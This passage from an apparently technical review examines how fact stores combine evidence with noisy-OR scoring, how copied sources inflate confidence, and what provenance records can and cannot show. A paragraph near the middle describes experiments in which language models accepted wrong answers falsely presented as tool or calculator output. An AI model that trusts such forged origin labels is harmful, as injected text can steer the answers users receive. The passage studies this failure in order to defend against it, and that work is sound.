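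Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, with errors inserted at a different rate for each of four simulated narrators. Of the 14,001 test claims, 4,057 had passed through a narrator graded "rejected", and the software quarantined all of them, which confirms that it follows its own rule. It worked out suitable grades for three of the four narrators from audits of past claims. It never graded the fourth, an old download program with the highest error rate (18 per cent), because too few of that program's claims were available for auditing in any one subject.

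In separate tests of agreement between chains, the software raised the grade for all 603 matching pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and for all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks by different authors. It correctly left the grade unchanged in eight other cases, including one in which both chains used models from the same family. But Raja had manually given good sources a weak grade so that there would be something to upgrade. The tests therefore show that the rule runs correctly, but do not establish whether upgraded claims are more often true than the others.

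The complete system served none of the corrupted claims, but it could serve at most 4.8 per cent of all claims. Its content check compared words and was inconclusive on most ordinary prose, so nearly everything went to reviewers or stayed in the queue. That ruled out the planned comparison with a simpler system serving the same share of claims. Keeping the chains seems feasible, but the evidence doesn't yet show that grading them improves the facts a store serves.

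### Several citations, one root

Recording roots matters only if sources often share them, and in web search they seem to. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a correctness check. Of these, 85 (33 per cent) cited several web pages for their main claim, but the pages didn't go back to at least two separate roots. Counting websites instead of roots would have missed the problem, because almost every answer cited more than one site. The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service, so the share may differ elsewhere.

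The researchers then built a benchmark of 1,160 search answers, adding documents and rewriting answers so that it covered every kind of failure. A judge checks, in order, whether the main claim has a citation, whether at least two sources support it, whether those sources have separate roots, and how the answer handles conflicts. Zhao and colleagues trained two small language models as judges. On the cases that reach the check for separate roots, the models had F-measures of 0.89 and 0.90, averaged over passes and failures.

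These scores measure how well a model finds visible signs of a common root, which is not enough to establish independence. The judges have far more to go on than the two bare reports in the theorem, since they see each document's text, address and date, and a republished story often includes signs of where it came from. But the benchmark's correct answers also come from reading the documents. Language models proposed and checked them, and human experts discarded the cases where they disagreed with the verdicts. If two articles rely on the same press release and neither contains any sign of it, the benchmark would count them as independent, and a judge that agreed would be marked correct.

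Zhao and colleagues also used one of their judges to train a model that writes search answers. According to a different judge, 43 per cent of the answers that reached the check for separate roots failed it before training, and 35 per cent failed it afterwards. The researchers kept the retrieved documents fixed during training. When all the documents supporting an answer go back to one root, the assistant can't add a second by writing the answer better and would have to search again.

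### Hidden causes and false origins

Even a complete record of roots can't prove that two supports are independent. Bara points out that two datasets may sample the same population, and that two documents may depend on a source nobody recorded. Raja acknowledges the same gap. The framework's software compares the narrators, model families and original sources of two chains, but two books that repeat the same inherited mistake would pass all three comparisons.

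Two language models from different families would too, although in Kohli's panel errors were almost as strongly correlated across families as within one. Version numbers have a similar weakness. Raja withdraws a model's grade when its version changes, but a company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the store also has to retest models on a schedule.

Provenance can show dependence more conclusively than independence. If a report derives only from reports the store already holds, and the model that wrote it added no knowledge of its own, the store should leave its confidence unchanged. Under the cautious view, agreement counts only when the reports are proven independent, but a provenance record can show at most that no connection between them is known. A store that follows this view has to decide how thorough a search for connections is enough, or agreement will never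 raise its confidence.

Declared origins can also be false, and a store that gives independent sources more weight creates a reason to hide copying. False claims about origin easily deceive language models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which nine open models solved arithmetic problems after seeing a wrong answer. All nine adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt presented it as a tool's output than when a user suggested it. They also adopted it more often when the user said a calculator had shown it than when the user only said they believed it, with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. The models could not check whether the calculator existed. The name of the tool made little difference.

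In the same experiments, models largely discounted a message repeated word for word, but gave further weight to a second, different message that proposed the same answer. This is sensible if different messages have different origins, but it also means that a reworded copy may get weight that an exact copy wouldn't, much as new wording misled the grouping program in Bara's experiment.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* proposes verifying the origin outside the text. If anyone who can write to the prompt can write "calculator output", those words are no evidence of where the number came from. A tool can attach a code computed with a secret key, and a separate program can check the code before the model sees the message. Bara suggests that cryptography could also let sources prove that their roots don't overlap without naming those roots, which would help a journalist who has to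 protect two informants.

Such a code proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true or that the sender didn't copy it. It also doesn't stop one person from setting up a hundred websites, each with a valid key and no recorded link to the others. To count them as one source, the store would need a record of who runs them.

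## How wrong the scores become, and when it changes a decision

Without a reliable record of origins, a store will sometimes count copies as independent supports and give a fact too high a score. The harm depends on how the store uses the score. If it is choosing between London and Paris as a birthplace, the right city only has to score higher than the other, so 0.8 works as well as 0.999. Defenders of multiplication usually have this use in mind. Liao and colleagues, for example, checked how often BeliefMem ranked the correct conclusion first (87.68 per cent of cases) and noted that its probabilities are not calibrated. But if a store admits every fact above 0.95, or tells users how much to trust an answer, the probabilities themselves have to be right.

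### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara measured how wrong the probabilities become when a language model reads the same document many times. The model estimates revenue from memos, as in the wording experiment. Each memo gives one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and the third as growth on the previous quarter. The model therefore has to do arithmetic, and it makes mistakes. True revenues average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and each memo adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 50.

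The answer is a number, so the test is *coverage* instead of a comparison between scores and the share of facts that are true. A program combines the reports into an estimate and a range that should contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. Coverage is the share of companies whose true revenue falls within their range. If coverage is far below 95 per cent, the ranges are too narrow and the program is overconfident.

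The first experiment used 300 companies with one memo each, and raised the number of reports per memo from 1 to 32. When the program treated the reports as independent, coverage fell from 94.0 to 26.3 per cent. Bara's figures imply that the stated standard deviation fell from 66 to 15, while the typical error rose from 63 to 84. With a single report, the program gives a lot of weight to the prior knowledge that revenues are usually near 500. With 32 reports treated as independent, it gives that knowledge almost no weight, although all 32 repeat the memo's error and often the same misreading.

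The second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them from 1 to 16. With one memo, assuming independence gave far lower coverage than allowing for the shared memo. With 16 memos, one per report, both methods had 92.7 per cent coverage and the same typical error, so having many reports is harmless if each has its own root.

In the first experiment, coverage still drifted down to 85.0 per cent even when the method allowed for the shared memo. The method assumes that the model's errors are independent each time it reads the memo. If they were, averaging 32 reports would cut the variance of the error from 7,627 to 2,678. The measured variance fell only from 9,177 to 7,510, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated that reading errors on the same memo had a correlation of 0.719. Allowing for this as well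 restored coverage to between 94.0 and 95.3 per cent, whatever the number of reports.

| What the program assumes | Coverage, 1 to 32 reports | Stated standard deviation, 32 reports | Typical error, 32 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports | 94.0%, falling to 26.3% | 15 | 84 |
| Shared memo, fresh reading errors | 85.0% to 94.0% | 46 | 67 |
| Shared memo, correlated reading errors | 94.0% to 95.3% | 62 | 59 |

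The last two columns follow from the published variances and scores. With the full correction, the stated standard deviation falls only from 66 with one report to 62 with 32, so the last 31 reports add very little.

Bara decided to test the full correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated the correlation on companies outside the test. The main limitation is that the study used one small model and one artificial task. Unlike that task, reading a birthplace off a page takes no arithmetic, so the errors may be rarer and less alike.

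### Admitting facts at 0.95

Suppose a store admits facts with a score of at least 0.95. Each support's confidence is the chance that its link to the fact holds, and the fact is true only if at least one link holds. Three supports at 0.7 give a score of 0.973, so the store admits the fact. If the supports are independent, 2.7 per cent of such facts should be false, but if all three are copies of one report, the figure is 30 per cent.

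In practice, only some of the facts with this pattern will rest on copies. If their share is x and the other facts have independent supports, the share of false facts is

0.027 + 0.273x.

The error rate stays below 5 per cent only if x is below 8.4 per cent. Replacing x with the correlation s in the same expression gives the error rate in the common-cause model. At a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of language models, 13 per cent of the admitted facts would be false.

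Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false fact does compared with the good a true fact does. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense if the harm is 19 times the good. In that case, admitting 1,000 facts that each have three supports at 0.7 brings a net gain of 973 − 27 × 19 = 460 if the supports are independent. If the supports are copies, it brings a net loss of 300 × 19 − 700 = 5,000, and the store should have rejected all the facts.

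A store with a threshold of 0.6 would be right to admit these facts in both cases, because 0.70 and 0.973 are above it. An inflated score changes the decision only when the true probability is below the threshold and the score is above it. This makes high thresholds more vulnerable to copying than low ones. Raising the threshold further doesn't help much, since four copies at 0.7 pass 0.99 and six pass 0.999.

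Enough supports can bring a noisy-OR score close to certainty. When each support has confidence 0.5, the second, third and fourth add 1.10, 0.85 and 0.76 to the log-odds, and later ones add close to 0.69 each. Twenty such supports give a score of 0.999999. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) is more optimistic about noisy-OR, stating that it "can never be driven to certainty by volume alone" because each further support adds less to the log-odds. The additions do shrink, but they don't approach zero, so the log-odds keep growing without limit.

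Wu also shows that a fixed threshold can go wrong even when all the supports are independent. In one example, each source reports a true claim 90 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time, and the prior is 0.2. A claim reported by two of three sources has a probability of 0.39, but a claim reported by two of six has a probability of 0.001, because four sources that would probably have reported a true claim did not.

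Noisy-OR can't distinguish these cases, and neither can any other rule that adds up weights for the sources that reported the claim and compares the total with a constant. The noisy-OR score depends only on the sum of −ln(1 − c) over the supports, and passes 0.95 when that sum reaches 3.0. The store therefore admits facts at lower probabilities as it consults more sources. In the example, each additional silent source lowers the log-odds by 2.08 without changing the score, and the probability falls faster when the sources are more reliable.

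This problem disappears if silence carries no information, for instance because a search never retrieved the page. Wu predicts from a mathematical argument that facts admitted based on many sources will be wrong more often than those admitted based on few, after allowing for how common true facts are in each group. Wu has not yet tested this prediction.

### Ranking with overlapping rules

Most of the evidence on ranking comes from *knowledge-graph completion*, in which a program predicts facts that are missing from a graph. Some of these programs learn rules from the existing facts and give each rule a confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct. Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, use three rules about employers as an example:

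- People work for a company where they were interns (0.64).
- People work for a company located in the same place as their university (0.44).
- People work for a company that cooperates with their university (0.41).

All three rules predict that Anna works for Google, but only the last two predict that Lisa does. Noisy-OR scores the prediction for Anna at 0.88 and the one for Lisa at 0.67, while keeping only the highest confidence gives 0.64 and 0.44. The last two rules overlap because companies are more likely to cooperate with nearby universities.

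Betz and colleagues prove that the result for supports also holds for rules. They accept a predicted fact if at least one of the rules behind it is true. The noisy-OR score is exact if the rules are independent, and the highest confidence is exact if every pair of rules is as strongly correlated as their confidences allow. For two rules with confidences of 0.64 and 0.44, the largest possible correlation is 0.66.

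Since neither assumption is realistic, the researchers also tried a compromise that applies noisy-OR to only the few strongest rules. They compared it with a method from *SAFRAN* (2021) that groups redundant rules before applying noisy-OR. That method searches for two similarity thresholds for each relation, one for predicting the subject and one for predicting the object.

The tests used rules from the program AnyBURL on four standard graphs. They measured the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer. It is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

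| Method | FB15k-237 | WNRR | Codex-M | Yago3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.321 | 0.482 | 0.309 | 0.477 |
| Highest confidence, with the next-best rules breaking ties | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.317 | 0.566 |
| Noisy-OR over all rules | 0.333 | 0.446 | 0.290 | 0.456 |
| Noisy-OR over the five strongest rules | 0.347 | 0.499 | 0.317 | 0.560 |
| Noisy-OR over a tuned number of rules | 0.349 | 0.499 | 0.326 | 0.568 |
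| Redundant rules grouped, then noisy-OR | 0.357 | 0.502 | 0.325 | 0.564 |

On three of the four graphs, multiplying over all the rules ranked answers worse than keeping only the highest confidence. On Yago3-10, it put the correct answer first 37 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the highest confidence with tie-breaking. So overcounting can worsen the ranking as well as the probabilities. But some multiplication can also help, since noisy-OR over a tuned number of rules matched or beat both versions of the highest-confidence method on every graph.

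Redundancy probably explains much of the damage. AnyBURL had learned 5.1 million rules for FB15k-237 and 7.4 million for Codex-M. Another program, AMIE3, learned only a fifth as many for FB15k-237. With those rules, noisy-OR over all of them scored 0.284, well above the 0.247 from taking the highest confidence with tie-breaking. But having fewer rules didn't always help. Noisy-OR still scored lower on WNRR and Yago3-10, even though AMIE3's rule sets for those graphs were also much smaller.

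Grouping redundant rules before combining their confidences gave the best results on two graphs, but it took about 24 hours on FB15k-237. Using only the five strongest rules took a minute and a half. This shortcut doesn't check which rules overlap, so all five may be largely redundant. It helps because it keeps a long list of weaker rules from adding to the score.

### Better order, worse probabilities

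In *CountTRuCoLa*, Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025) measured ranking and confidence on the same predictions. Their program forecasts future facts from dated ones, and they tested it on ICEWS14, a graph of political events. For each method, they compared how often the top answer was correct with that answer's average score. The two would be equal for a well-calibrated method.

| Method | Top answer correct | Average score of top answer |
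|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 32.9% | 27.1% |
| Noisy-OR over 100 rules | 34.0% | 56.6% |
| Noisy-OR over 10 rules | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| Noisy-OR over 10 rules, with decay | 35.9% | 42.2% |

These results support the defenders of multiplication on one point, that a method's calibration is a poor guide to how well it ranks answers. Noisy-OR over 100 rules overstated its accuracy by 23 percentage points, yet it chose the correct answer slightly more often than the highest-confidence method, whose scores were much better calibrated.

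The decay in the last row multiplies the second-highest confidence by 0.8, the third by 0.64 and so on, before applying noisy-OR. It lowered the average score by nine points and hardly changed the ranking. On most of the graphs tested, a decay factor between 0.5 and 0.8 gave the best rankings, which Gastinger and colleagues attribute to partial correlation between rules. But the decay depends only on a rule's position in the list, so it treats copies and independent rules the same way, and four copies with confidence 0.7 would still reach 0.953.

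Another approach is to learn from the graph which rules apply together. Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, fit a joint probability distribution to the rules without assuming independence. On the CoDEx-S graph, their method put the correct answer in the top ten 42.6 per cent of the time with 1,000 rules, while AnyBURL needed 20,000 rules to do as well. The average number of rules used per query fell from 15.9 to 1.7, which suggests that most of the agreement among AnyBURL's rules contributed little to the ranking.

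Across eight graphs, Patil and colleagues' method used 70 to 96 per cent fewer rules and kept about 91 per cent of AnyBURL's best performance, which means it usually loses some accuracy. They tested only ranking, so their results don't show whether modelling the dependence made the probabilities more accurate.

### When copying changes the order

Suppose one fact has five supports with confidence 0.6 and another has two with confidence 0.8. Noisy-OR gives them 0.99 and 0.96. If the five supports are copies of one report and the other two are independent, the correct probabilities are 0.60 and 0.96, so noisy-OR ranks the wrong fact higher. A decay of 0.8 still ranks the first fact higher, at 0.933 to 0.928. Keeping only the highest confidence gives the right order, at 0.6 and 0.8, but underrates the second fact.

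Noisy-OR ranks facts correctly when they differ only in how many supports they have. For example, if all supports have a confidence of 0.7 and share a common cause with s = 0.2, the correct probabilities for two, three and five supports are 0.87, 0.92 and 0.94, while noisy-OR gives 0.91, 0.973 and 0.998. These scores are too high but in the right order, so the store can correct them with Platt scaling.

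Noisy-OR can rank two facts wrongly even when their supports are similarly dependent, if the supports differ in strength. If both facts in the earlier example have a common cause with s = 0.2, the correct probabilities are 0.91 for the fact with five weaker supports and 0.93 for the fact with two stronger ones, but noisy-OR again ranks the fact with five supports first. This happens whenever s is above 0.13, because additional supports can't reduce the chance of a shared failure, and that chance is higher for the weaker supports. The order can be wrong even when all the supports are independent. If the scores are symmetric reliabilities and the prior is 0.5, the odds rule gives 0.88 and 0.94, so the fact with two supports should still rank first.

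Copying can also leave the ranking unchanged when the store chooses between rival answers. If all supports have equal confidence, noisy-OR ranks answers by how many supports they have. Suppose the true birthplace has two evidence roots and a false one has one. If websites copy every root equally often, the true answer still has twice as many supports. The false answer wins only if websites copy its root more than twice as often as the average root behind the true answer.

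In Li and colleagues' data, removing copies made little difference for stocks, where the copied data was mostly accurate, but corrected nearly half of the errors for flights, where much of the copied data was wrong.

The ranking of facts is most likely to be wrong when popular falsehoods are copied more often than obscure truths. Suppose twenty fan sites repeat one false story about a film star's birthplace, and each counts as a support at 0.3. Noisy-OR gives the story a score of 0.999. Two archives independently record the birthplace of a little-known village doctor, and with each counted at 0.7, that fact scores 0.91. If the store sends its lowest-scoring facts to human reviewers, they will check the doctor's birthplace first and may never reach the film star's.

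Reviewers who check only low-scoring facts would also miss a mistake that one extractor has repeated on many pages, as happened in Google's extractions. They should therefore also check a random sample of the store's highest-scoring facts.
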